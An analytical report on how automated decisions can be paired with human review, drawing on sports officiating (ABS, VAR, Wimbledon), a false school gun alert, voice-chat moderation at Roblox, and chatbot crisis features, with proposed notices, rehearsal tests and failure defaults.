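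Baseball's reception of ABS was favourable, but national polls showed less enthusiasm and a good deal of indifference. In Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026), a survey of 1,536 adults just before the season, 42% of baseball fans were looking forward to ABS, down from 47% a year earlier. Talker Research (2026) found that 38% of 2,000 Americans supported the system and 42% were undecided.

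Supporters in England were already unhappy with VAR before the World Cup. In a Football Supporters' Association survey of almost 8,000 supporters in early 2026, 75.7% opposed the use of VAR, according to Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026). But YouGov's *59% of fans believe VAR has worked badly in the Prem* reports that only 18% of regular Premier League viewers wanted to abolish it.

The two results can be reconciled. The association asked for a yes or no answer, and its respondents were self-selected and mostly regular match-goers. YouGov also offered the option of keeping VAR with changes, which 68% chose. An operator who asks users only whether they like automated moderation could likewise conclude that they want it shut down when they want it fixed.

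Anger at the World Cup centred on particular decisions. Egypt scored a second goal against Argentina in the 67th minute, but the referee cancelled it after the VAR flagged a possible foul much earlier in the move. Argentina won. Michigan Public's *At the World Cup, has 'VAR' gone too far?* (2026) also mentions a Colombian goal disallowed because of an attacker's toe. Croatia's coach, Zlatko Dalić, said after a defeat that such decisions "take the joy out of football", according to Morocco World News (2026).

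Most Britons following the tournament supported VAR's new powers to review mistaken second yellow cards (73%) and corner kicks (54%), according to a YouGov poll (2026). However, YouGov published the results before the round of 16, in which Egypt lost to Argentina. People can also support a power in principle but dislike how officials use it.

### Is it the delay?

ABS challenges are much quicker than football reviews at the monitor. In an earlier survey of 9,645 supporters, reported by MyJoyOnline, almost 92% said that VAR decisions took too long. A 2024 YouGov poll found that 74% of Premier League viewers wanted a time limit. In the 2026 supporters' survey, 93% supported goal-line technology, which tells the referee almost instantly whether the ball has crossed the line.

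Faster reviews would probably help, but they would not remove the most common complaint in that survey, in which 91.7% of respondents said VAR had taken the spontaneous joy out of celebrating a goal. The VAR checks every goal, so supporters can't be sure a goal will count until the check ends, even if it takes only 20 seconds.

In baseball, doubt about whether a call will stand is rarer and ends sooner. Brandt (2026) explains in *ABS is coming, but the human touch still matters in umpiring* that a player has two seconds to challenge a call. Most calls go unchallenged, so the crowd usually knows almost at once that a call is final. A platform could give users the same certainty by telling them clearly which decisions are still open to review and when that review will close.

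The surveys show that people dislike waiting, but none of them compared short and long reviews of the same decision. Designers therefore can't use them to estimate how much acceptance would rise if a review were cut from one minute to 20 seconds.

### Is it who asks for the review?

Baseball came close to testing this. In the first half of the 2024 season, Triple-A, the highest minor league, had a machine call every pitch in three games each week and human umpires call pitches in the other three, with challenges allowed (*Triple-A to employ challenge system over full ABS for rest of season*, 2024). ESPN's *ABS challenge system set to fully be used in Triple-A* gives preference figures from a league memo, and Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reports a separate internal poll.

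| Preferred system | Team personnel (memo) | Fans (memo) | Players and field staff (separate poll) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human umpires with challenges | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Human umpires alone | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Machine calls every pitch | 11% | 23% | 8% |

If the tracking is accurate, the machine would get the most calls right, yet it was the least popular choice in all three groups, behind even umpires with no correction. This is good evidence that accuracy alone is not enough for acceptance, although neither report gives a sample size.

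It is weaker evidence that people want to start the review themselves, because the two systems differed in other ways. Challenges leave most of the umpire's job intact and give teams a new tactic. The league also used full automation from Tuesday to Thursday and challenges at weekends, when the crowds may have been different.

Some of the appeal of challenges had little to do with fairness. Lee and colleagues asked 32 viewers of a fully automated league what challenges add to a game, and their answers suggested that fans may enjoy challenges as a new way to judge players' ability. That appeal does not extend to someone waiting to learn whether a platform will close his account.

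South Korea is the best counterexample, because its baseball fans evidently accept automated calls without needing challenges. The machine calls every pitch in the country's top league, and Starnews (2026) reports very high satisfaction among fans, because the system treats both teams alike and has ended long arguments with umpires. *'Machines Don't Lie' ABS awareness overwhelming 94.6%* (Park, 2026) reports that 81% of fans in a league survey thought recent changes had been positive. The question also covered other changes, such as a pitch clock, so the 81% doesn't measure support for automated calls alone.

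Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred* (2025) reports that American umpires seemingly would have preferred full automation to a challenge system. One possible reason is embarrassment, since every successful challenge shows an umpire's mistake to the whole stadium. In football, 47.2% of the fans in the 2026 supporters' survey backed a limited challenge system. The preference for challenges is well supported among American players, less clear among fans and possibly reversed among the officials under review.

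### Is it seeing the evidence?

After an ABS challenge, the scoreboard and the broadcast show where the pitch crossed the plate, and the umpire announces the new count. Football spectators often get less information. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 82% of Premier League viewers wanted to see the footage while the video officials were watching it, and 79% wanted to hear the officials talk. In the 2026 supporters' survey, 58% wanted to keep referees' announcements in the stadium.

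These figures show that people want to see the evidence, but not that seeing it makes them accept the decision. Secrecy did harm in the Qatar match, where the graphic was missing. But people were also angry about offside decisions that FIFA normally illustrates, because a clear picture of a toe beyond the line can make the rule look silly.

Showing the evidence can also expose bad officiating. After six of umpire C.B. Bucknor's calls were reversed in one game, Boston's manager Alex Cora said, "Everybody sees it." That exposure may lower trust in the umpire while raising trust in the system that corrected him. An operator that shows users its classifier's mistakes should expect the same effect, but should still show them because users can't point out errors they never see.

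### Is it whether the question can be measured?

Football fans are more likely to think VAR has worked badly on matters of judgment than on measurable questions. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 13% thought so for whether the ball had crossed the goal line, 37% for offside, 52% for straight red cards and 58% for penalties. The sample of 434 regular viewers gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the gaps between offside and the two judgment calls are too large to be chance.

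The pattern was less clear in 2024. Goal-line decisions already stood out, with 39% of viewers saying VAR handled them well and 9% saying it handled them badly. But viewers rated offside decisions no better than penalties, and about half had no opinion on each. Goal-line decisions are also nearly instant, so viewers may like them as much for their speed as for their use of measurement.

Precise measurement can also shift the dispute from the facts to the rule. Kevin Baxter of the Los Angeles Times, quoted in The Week's *Is VAR spoiling the World Cup?* (2026), said that most of the tournament's VAR reviews up to the round of 16 were technically correct, but many of the offences were too slight to notice. People angry about an offside call decided by a toe usually accept the measurement but doubt that the rule was meant to penalise such a small margin.

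In Korea, the batter Oh Ji-hwan told Starnews (2026) that the automated strike zone seems to vary by stadium and by pitcher, which creates some doubt about its fairness. He was not asking for human umpires back. A voice platform that bans a word could face complaints about both the rule and the program's accuracy. A speaker may admit that he said the word but think the rule should not apply between friends, or he may say that the program misheard him.

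People usually complain about inconsistency when decisions are a matter of judgment. Morocco World News identifies this as the main concern about VAR, because similar incidents have led to different outcomes. *Football Fan Aggression* suggests that three or five officials could vote on fouls in important matches, and that football should assess such schemes for procedural fairness as well as accuracy. A vote would reduce the influence of one official's habits, but the proposal has not been trialled.

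Of the four explanations, measurability has the most direct support from fans, and the preference for challenges has the most from players. The effect of showing evidence is still mostly conjecture. A fifth possibility, which none of the surveys tested, is that people simply resent reviews that take more away from them. A successful ABS challenge usually changes one pitch among hundreds, while VAR can take away the only goal of a match.

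### Appeals, explanations and human reviewers online

Studies of automated decisions come closer to the position of a muted speaker, and their results are mixed.

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked participants to compare ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. They were drawn to it partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable result.

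Offering an appeal does not necessarily make a decision seem fairer. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against content moderation in a large online experiment. None improved people's ratings of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants contested the decision itself, but they also raised objections that an appeal form mostly can't resolve, about the use of automation, inconsistent enforcement and the purpose of moderating at all.

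The two studies are compatible because the first measured which review people would choose, and the second measured how people felt about a decision against them. A person can insist on the right to appeal and still think the decision was unfair.

*"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Of these, 37% did not understand why their post was removed. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say that they would post again.

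*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), a separate analysis of 32 million Reddit posts, found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Neither study assigned explanations at random, so communities that explain their decisions may also be better run in other ways. Still, an operator has little reason to wait for a human moderator before explaining an automated decision.

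### Reassurance without accuracy

An operator could misuse these findings by adding an appeal button and a polite message signed with a human name, without reducing its error rate. If most flags are wrong, as in the earlier illustration with Roblox's error rates, these changes would do very little for people muted by mistake.

An older experiment suggests that this kind of reassurance can work. For *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a work goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late rated it fairer than those who had no say. A review may therefore make a decision seem fairer even when it cannot change the outcome.

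Video assistant referees (VAR) made football decisions more accurate in trials, but most English fans still think the system works badly. Approval can be higher or lower than accuracy warrants, so an operator should not use satisfaction scores as evidence that its decisions are right.

The best reply to the objection is that acceptance can improve accuracy, because people who trust a review are more likely to use it. In the earlier example, platform A wrongly muted 500 speakers, and only 45 of them appealed. If a process that speakers trusted tripled the number of appeals, reviewers could correct another 90 mistakes. Listeners may also report threats that the program missed if they expect someone to act.

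That argument is plausible, but it holds only if the review is real. Users who always get the same automatic refusal will stop appealing, and the operator will lose the reports it needs. The argument also assumes something about users' behaviour that the fairness ratings don't test. An operator can check this assumption by counting appeals and reports before and after it changes its notices, and by having a panel judge a sample of the refusals. If satisfaction rises while the panel keeps finding wrong refusals, the objection is right about that operator.

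### What to tell the person affected

Platforms should tell people about an interim action as soon as it starts. For the player in the building game, the notice could read:

> A program muted you at 8:42 pm because it classed "I know where your house is" as a possible threat. This mute is temporary, and no person has decided yet whether you broke a rule. A moderator will listen to the conversation by 8:52. If nobody has done so by then, the mute will end. You can write or record a reply here to explain what you meant, and the moderator will see it before deciding. If you did not break a rule, we will unmute you and delete the warning from your record. We are sorry that we can't give you back the time you missed.

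The notice quotes the remark because "harmful behaviour" alone wouldn't tell the speaker what he had said wrong. Once he sees the quote, he may realise at once that the program missed the game's context. His explanation, "I was going to raid his house in the game", is what the moderator most needs to know. The platform should ask for it before the moderator decides, while it can still change the result. In the 1990 experiment, a chance to speak also did most to make the process seem fair when it came before the decision.

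An operator must be able to meet the review time it promises. If nine out of ten recent cases received an answer within ten minutes, ten minutes is a reasonable promise, provided that something definite happens when a case takes longer. "We will review this soon" commits the operator to nothing. A platform with no moderators on duty should also tell users that none are available.

The promise to reverse a penalty should cover all of it. Lifting a mute is of limited use if the warning stays on the record and counts towards a later suspension. The notice should also state what can't be restored, because pretending otherwise would insult the person who lost it.

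After the review, a second message should give the decision and a reason specific to the case. "You were talking about a house in the game, so we have removed the warning" is enough. If the moderator could not tell what the speaker meant, the message should say so and confirm that the penalty is over. If the moderator upheld the mute, the message should name the rule and the deciding fact, and explain how to appeal.

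The listener also needs a message, because she may have heard a real threat and won't know about the review unless she is told. The platform can tell her that it has temporarily stopped the speaker from contacting her, ask if he knows her address, and explain how to get urgent help. It should not tell her about his past warnings or tell him that she made a report.

Sometimes a full explanation would be dangerous. If a program flags an adult for possible manipulation of a child, quoting the flagged message could teach the adult what to avoid or prompt them to move the child to another service. The operator can limit the first notice to the restriction, the expected time of the review and how to reply. A moderator should then decide how much more to disclose, so that the operator does not routinely cite "safety reasons" to avoid explaining anything.

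Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts for breaking the rules. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it. If a platform writes the statement for lawyers and a 12-year-old can't follow it, the people who most need it won't understand it.

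## Testing the hand-off from machine to human

If a notice gives 8:52 as the deadline for a moderator to listen to a clip, somebody has to get the clip to the moderator and the answer back in time. That exchange can fail even if the program and the reviewer both work well. At Wimbledon in July 2025, nobody told the umpire that part of the line-calling system was off. At a Maryland high school that October, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but police still handcuffed a student.

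### The missing call on Centre Court

Live line calling in tennis announces "out" and "fault" but makes no sound when a ball lands in. Announcing every good shot would be too disruptive in a long rally, so players treat silence as "in" and play on. But they would hear the same silence if the camera system were switched off.

The failure came on 6 July, in a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia and Sonay Kartal of Britain.

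1. The operators switched off ball tracking on part of the server's side of the court. They normally shut the system down between matches, and somebody did so during this one by mistake, the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, says in AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025).
2. The system missed three calls there in one game. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, made the first two himself, without knowing that the tracking was off.
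3. Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set when Kartal hit a backhand long. No call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and Helwerth halted play.
4. He told the crowd he was checking whether the system was running, and made a phone call. He then announced that it had been unable to track the point, and ordered a replay.
5. Pavlyuchenkova missed a forehand on the replayed point and lost the game a few points later, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). "You took the game away from me," she told Helwerth. She still won the match.

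Helwerth had more power than he used, because under the rules quoted in BBC's *'Human error'*, the chair umpire makes the call if the system fails to, and replays the point only if he cannot tell where the ball landed. He can do this only for a shot that ends the point or after a player stops. If Pavlyuchenkova had hit the ball back and played on, he could not have ruled on it afterwards. He also had no video to consult, and Pavlyuchenkova had no right to challenge.

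Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen the ball out, but Bolton assumed he had not seen it properly. If Pavlyuchenkova is right, he had the authority to call the ball out and had seen that it was, yet he chose the remedy meant for an umpire who could not tell. She thought he might have been scared to take such a big decision. An official who rarely has to call a line may also hesitate when he suddenly has to do it in place of the machine.

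The umpire could make the call, so the management professor Feng Li overstates the case when he argues, in Armstrong (2025), that the lack of a challenge or human override left the system brittle. His other point, that mixing people and technology blurs responsibility, fits the incident better. Bolton said the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should both have warned Helwerth, and *Wimbledon chiefs retain confidence in line-calling tech despite Sunday’s blunder* (Crooks, 2025) reports that she blamed a breakdown in communication. Helwerth had already made two calls that the system should have made, yet nobody stopped the match in response.

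The club then removed the operators' ability to switch off tracking by hand. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off* (2025) reports that the club said the error could not happen again. This is a good fix for that mistake, but a broken camera or a lost connection could produce the same silence.

For 2026 the club added "out" and "fault" signals to the scoreboards on every court, because spectators had struggled to hear the calls. These signals would not have exposed the 2025 failure, since a scoreboard with no signal could mean either that the ball was in or that nothing was tracking it. A light that stays on only while tracking works would distinguish the two.

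The club also introduced video review on six courts. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* explains that players can request unlimited reviews of certain decisions by the umpire, such as whether the ball bounced twice or a player touched the net, but they still cannot challenge line calls. This restriction is reasonable while the tracking works, because ordinary video would probably be less accurate, but it removes one way of discovering that the tracking has failed.

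### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert is a program that searches security-camera images for guns. Baltimore County's school system introduced it in 2023 and has connected it to thousands of cameras. When it flags an object, trained staff in the central safety office validate or cancel the alert, and only they are supposed to notify the police. Other staff receive the messages "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

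On 20 October 2025, the program flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The table combines the official timeline with findings by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, as reported by The Baltimore Banner.

| Time | What happened | What the people involved knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The program sent an alert, which reached five people in the school system and ten in the police department | All of them had a picture of a possible gun |
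| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it | The three reviewers knew it was false, and the system sent out a cancellation |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours | The principal had not noticed the cancellation |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived | The call was for a suspicious person with a weapon |

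Police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him. They then looked at the picture together, and several decided it looked more like a bag than a weapon, WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports.

The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation text. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

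The superintendent said the program had raised an alert for people to check, as it was supposed to. The reviewers checked it quickly and correctly. Their decision came 11 minutes before the principal's call but did not prevent the police response, even though one of the three reviewers worked with the police department. Sending the principal a picture of a possible gun "for awareness" was also likely to cause problems, because few people could look at such a picture from their own school and do nothing.

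Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They allege that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). Their lawyers allege that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*). The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. If the 90% figure is accurate, the scores look badly calibrated, although high-scoring alerts may be correct more often than the rest.

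The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it looks at moving objects and does not consider race. That reasoning is based on how the software works, not on a comparison of false-alarm rates for Black and white students. Allen's grandfather still believed that race had played a part, and asked whether the principal would have reported white students. An audit of alerts could test for bias in the software, but his question concerns the people who receive the alerts.

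Most of the changes afterwards involved training. In November 2025, the school system retrained administrators and its police partners, told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials, and arranged for school police officers to be reminded of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations. It had reported training staff before the launch, but the inspector general could not verify this because there were no attendance logs.

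Training alone is a weak safeguard because it depends on a frightened person remembering the procedure. The students' lawyers propose a stronger safeguard in Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers. This could stop the response even if a principal made the same mistake again.

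### Four tests to run before launch

Each case exposed a fault that a rehearsal might have found. An operator should rehearse with recorded conversations or volunteers, so that no real user loses protection during a test. The time limits below are suggestions for a voice platform.

| Test | What to measure | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off unannounced | Time until the person in charge knows, and how many violations pass meanwhile | Staff learn of it from a user, or take more than a minute |
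| Delay the reviewer | What has happened to each case at its deadline | A penalty outlasts its limit, or an urgent case reaches nobody else |
| Cancel after action has begun | Time until everyone with the alert, or a copy, has stopped | Anyone starts or continues a serious action after the cancellation |
| Flood the queue | Longest wait for an urgent case, and how many cases disappear | An urgent case misses its limit, or any case vanishes without a record |

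**Switching the system off.** The test should include partial failures, such as an outage in one language or one region, because Wimbledon's system was off for only part of one side of a court. It is better to send a test clip with a known answer through every part of the system each minute, and raise an alarm if the answer doesn't come back, than to rely on an operator noticing that flags have stopped. In the earlier illustration with Roblox's error rates, the program flags about 1% of clips, so a server handling 100 clips a minute should produce about one flag a minute. Five minutes without a flag would happen by chance only about once in 150 times. A server handling ten clips a minute would need 50 minutes without a flag to give the same confidence.

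The same rehearsal can show whether moderators use their authority. While the program is off, the testers should play them some obvious abuse. If the moderators wait for a score or ask a manager's permission, the operator has the problem Pavlyuchenkova described at Wimbledon.

To test how the system handles a late review, reviewers should leave some planted cases unanswered for twice the promised time, without warning the rest of the staff. During the delay, short mutes should still end on schedule and urgent cases should move to a second person. Someone should also phone the review team about a case, as the Kenwood principal tried to do, because a prompt decision is of little use to a colleague who can't find out what it was.

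To test a late cancellation, one participant should forward a screenshot of the alert before the cancellation goes out. The students' lawyers allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, and a screenshot doesn't change when an alert is cancelled. The testers then need to trace every copy, because counting only the official recipients would miss the people most likely to act on old information. A link that always opens the current status would be safer than a screenshot.

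At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. If a correction has to go from the safety office to a dispatcher, then to a supervisor and then to the officers, and each step takes two minutes, it reaches the officers just as they arrive. A test of that chain should use dispatchers who know it is an exercise and should never send armed officers.

Some public agencies have had no plan for this. Kurz reports in *Human error, poor safeguards contribute to false missile alarm, FCC finds* that, after Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, the chairman of the US communications regulator said the state's emergency agency had lacked a plan for a false alert. The delay in correcting the message made the problem worse.

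A test that floods the review queue has to include harmless cases that look urgent. Suppose 600 cases arrive at once, 20 of them urgent, and the team clears six a minute. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, an urgent one could wait 100 minutes. If they take urgent cases first, they finish the last of the 20 in under four minutes. But if the program wrongly marks another 180 cases as urgent, finishing those 20 could take about 33 minutes.

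The alerts also have to reach someone who can call for help. During the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, police officers pressed emergency buttons on their radios. ASIS's *Flood of Panic Calls Overwhelmed Capitol Police Protocols on 6 January* reports that most of those alerts never went out over police radio and the watch commander did not know about at least some of them. An operator should check that a supervisor learns of a surge in alerts while there is still time to bring in more staff.

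A few successful rehearsals prove little, although a single failure is enough to stop a launch. After 20 rehearsals without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 rehearsals without a failure. Rehearsals are therefore better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. The operator should repeat them after any change to the software, the staff or the contact list.

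### Defaults when something fails

The right default depends on which part has failed.

| What has failed | New actions | Actions already under way | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is off, or its scores are unreliable | Stop automated penalties, let people decide, and tell users if nobody can | Lift those the fault may have caused, and let the rest run to their limit | The supervisor on duty |
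| The reviewer is late | Keep using only short, reversible steps | End them at their limit, but pass urgent cases to another person | Any reviewer on duty |
| Nobody can confirm an alert's status | Do not call the police on the alert alone | Tell responders at once that the alert is unconfirmed | The reviewers named for that alert |

A system should stop acting when a fault casts doubt on its decisions. If a classifier begins flagging ordinary greetings, it will raise more false alarms every minute, so the supervisor should be able to switch off its penalties without asking an engineer. The classifier should keep monitoring if possible, so that people can still see what it would have flagged.

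The program should keep an interim action in place while the original reason for it still holds. Suppose it has separated two players after a possible threat and then loses its connection. The lost connection is not evidence about whether the threat was real, so the program should keep the players apart until the time limit rather than reconnect them immediately.

Overriding a cancellation is harder. The students' lawyers want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides one. The objection is that reviewers can miss a real gun, and a principal who spots it should not have to wait for them to agree.

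The procedure should distinguish a cancelled alert from new evidence. A principal who has only the picture from a cancelled alert should need the reviewers' agreement before using it to call the police. A principal who sees someone holding a gun should call immediately and tell the dispatcher what they saw and that reviewers had cancelled an earlier alert. The officers can then judge how much to rely on each.

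## Two worked designs for live AI systems

The moderator in the building game and a chatbot talking to someone who may be suicidal both have to respond within seconds, and both can ask a person to review the decision later. They differ in how much the reviewer can undo. Lifting a ten-minute mute undoes most of the mistake, but nobody can take back a message telling a mother that her son has been talking about suicide.

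### What voice platforms do now

Roblox scores speech in windows of up to 15 seconds. When it chose that length, three-quarters of voice-chat utterances were shorter, and a longer window would have slowed the response. A window that captures "I know where your house is" would miss the players' plan, made a minute earlier, to raid that house. By June 2026, Roblox was handling 10,000 voice requests a second at peak.

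Roblox has described its model's input in two ways. In 2024 the company said the model scored sound directly, because transcribing every conversation would be too slow. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes software that transcribes speech and a second model that classifies the text. If the newer account is complete, the program does not use tone of voice, so a moderator who listens to the recording has evidence that the program lacks.

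A user's first violation brings an on-screen notice, and later ones bring time-outs from chat, according to the January edition of Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026). Time-outs for chat violations last from five minutes to several days, depending on how many violations there are and how severe they are, according to the February edition of *Safety Snapshot* (2026). Users who repeatedly violate the rules can lose their accounts. Human staff deal with rare cases, complex investigations and appeals.

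Other platforms use similar steps. Rec Room's *State of Voice Moderation* lists a friendly warning, a temporary mute, a longer mute and finally a ban. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties for voice, text and usernames since the launch of Black Ops 6. Modulate, which supplies the program, explains that in the early Call of Duty rollout, the program sent likely violations to the game's publisher for review.

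Warnings appear to help. After its first rollout, Roblox measured 11.4% fewer violations per minute of speech and 15.3% fewer reports of severe voice abuse. In Call of Duty, repeat offences fell by 43% in one game and 38% in another from December 2024. These are the companies' own figures, and other changes to the games could also have reduced repeat offences.

Users have 30 days to appeal to Roblox, or six months in the European Union, and the company reviews each decision only once. EU users made 3,130,004 appeals in 2025, covering every kind of content. Roblox fully reversed 390,857 decisions, or 12.5%, and its median response time was under an hour. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users across all platforms succeeded in overturning about 30% of the 165 million EU decisions they contested.

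Roblox's lower overturn rate does not show that it makes fewer mistakes. Its report also omits the total number of suspensions and account closures, so readers cannot calculate what share of them users appealed. The report lists 2,755,763 appeals against these penalties, but its count of 599,248 penalties includes only those Roblox imposed on its own initiative, not those that followed a user's report.

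A fast median is also weak evidence that the answers are good. In *Voice chat moderation AI frequently hallucinates, resulting in a false ban*, a post on Roblox's developer forum, a user complains that they were banned without being given a reason and that their appeal ended with "We are unable to assist in this matter". Roblox replied that it could not reproduce the error.

### A design for voice chat

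In the table below, (O) marks a choice based mainly on evidence from officiating, (A) one based on evidence about AI systems, and (J) one based on judgment. The program makes each first decision within 15 seconds (A), except for account suspensions, which can wait.

| What the program detects | Interim action | Reviewer and deadline | If nobody answers | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
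| A weak sign of abuse, such as one ordinary flag | None against the speaker; offer the listener a button to block or report (A) | None, unless the listener reports it or an audit picks it (A) | Nothing changes | The listener can still report it later |
| Probable abuse of one person | Stop the two players hearing each other (J) | Moderator, 10 minutes (J) | Contact resumes, unless the listener has blocked the speaker (O) | Restore contact and clear the record |
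| Probable abuse of a whole group | Mute the speaker (J) | Moderator, 10 minutes (J) | The mute ends (O) | Unmute, clear the record and apologise |
| An adult may be manipulating a child | Close contact between the two (J) | Child-safety specialist, 2 minutes, then a second one (J) | Contact stays closed for up to 24 hours while staff keep passing the case on (J) | Reopen contact and clear the record |
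| A threat of violence outside the game | Stop contact and ask the listener if the speaker knows their address (J) | Reviewer on duty, 2 minutes, then another (J) | The case keeps moving, with no automatic call to the police (A) | Tell the police at once that the alert was wrong |
| A possible case for suspending an account | Only the steps above | Moderator decides; someone else hears any appeal (O) | No suspension (J) | Restore the account and clear the record |

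Moderators could not check every flag. If 1% of harmless clips were flagged and each took 30 seconds to check, the false alarms alone would occupy about 3,000 moderators at once at Roblox's 2026 peak. Roblox's own system may flag a smaller share of harmless clips. The company said in 2024 that it used "conservative thresholds" for warnings because violations are rare in ordinary chat.

Asking the listener is an easier way to get evidence. Call of Duty (2024) found that only one in five users had reported the abuse its voice system detected, so waiting for reports would miss most of it. The system could instead show a "report" button just after a flagged remark to the listener, who knows how it sounded. In the earlier illustration with Roblox's error rates, a flag has about a 6% chance of being right. If a listener is ten times as likely to press the button after real abuse as after a false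 alarm, a report raises that chance to 38%, well above the one-in-six chance that justified a mute in the earlier worked example.

Players could use the report button to silence a rival. To limit the damage, a single report separates only the two people involved. Any platform with a block button already lets users stop hearing someone, and blocking doesn't affect that person's other conversations.

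Flags that no moderator has confirmed should never count towards a heavier penalty. Suppose the program checks 200 clips of an innocent player's speech in an evening. At a 1% false-alarm rate, he gets two wrong flags on average, enough to make him look like a repeat offender under a system of rising penalties. Even at one false alarm in 10,000 clips, he would get two in a hundred evenings. A player whose accent the program often misinterprets would get them much faster. Football had the same problem with mistaken second yellow cards. A short time-out will often end before anyone answers an appeal, so the main benefit of winning the appeal is a clean record.

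Longer suspensions change behaviour, at least for a while. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes two experiments with close to 800,000 Roblox users who had broken rules on harassment, bullying or scams. First-time offenders suspended for a day reoffended at a 13% lower rate than those suspended for an hour. For second-time offenders, suspending them for three days instead of one cut the rate by 4%. The effect lasted at least three weeks before fading, and time spent on the platform fell by 2% at most.

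This supports a day's suspension after a moderator has confirmed a violation, but not after a flag alone. An innocent speaker has no bad behaviour to change, so the suspension would take away a day's access without improving anything.

The expiring mute is modelled on rugby's yellow card, which ends after ten minutes unless the reviewer upgrades it. The mute's ten-minute length is a judgment call, and an operator should shorten it if its moderators usually answer in three. The child-safety row deliberately breaks the pattern because a child who gives out an address cannot take it back, whereas a mistake by the program stops two people who may barely know each other from talking for a day. A specialist should see the case within minutes, since a falsely accused older brother would have good reason to be angry.

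Moderators also need to hear the minutes before the flagged clip, so it matters how long the platform keeps recordings. According to Roblox's *How can I stay safe while using voice chat?*, the company deletes recordings after seven days unless someone has reported a violation or a system has detected one. A listener who reports a missed threat on the eighth day may find no evidence left, and an audit of unflagged clips has to draw its sample within those seven days.

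### What chatbot developers do now

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Some of them tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died.

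ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, trains it to refuse instructions for self-harm, to show local crisis lines and to encourage people to contact someone they trust. In the United States, the line is 988, by call or text, and OpenAI directs people elsewhere to Find A Helpline, an online directory. In May 2026 the company added an optional alert to a friend or relative, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as follows:

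1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice with the general reason and advice on what to say. It includes no part of the conversation.

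Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* quotes the notice as saying that the user "may be going through a difficult time". OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells recipients that they are not responsible for the person's safety and should call emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also get an alert after automated and human review, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

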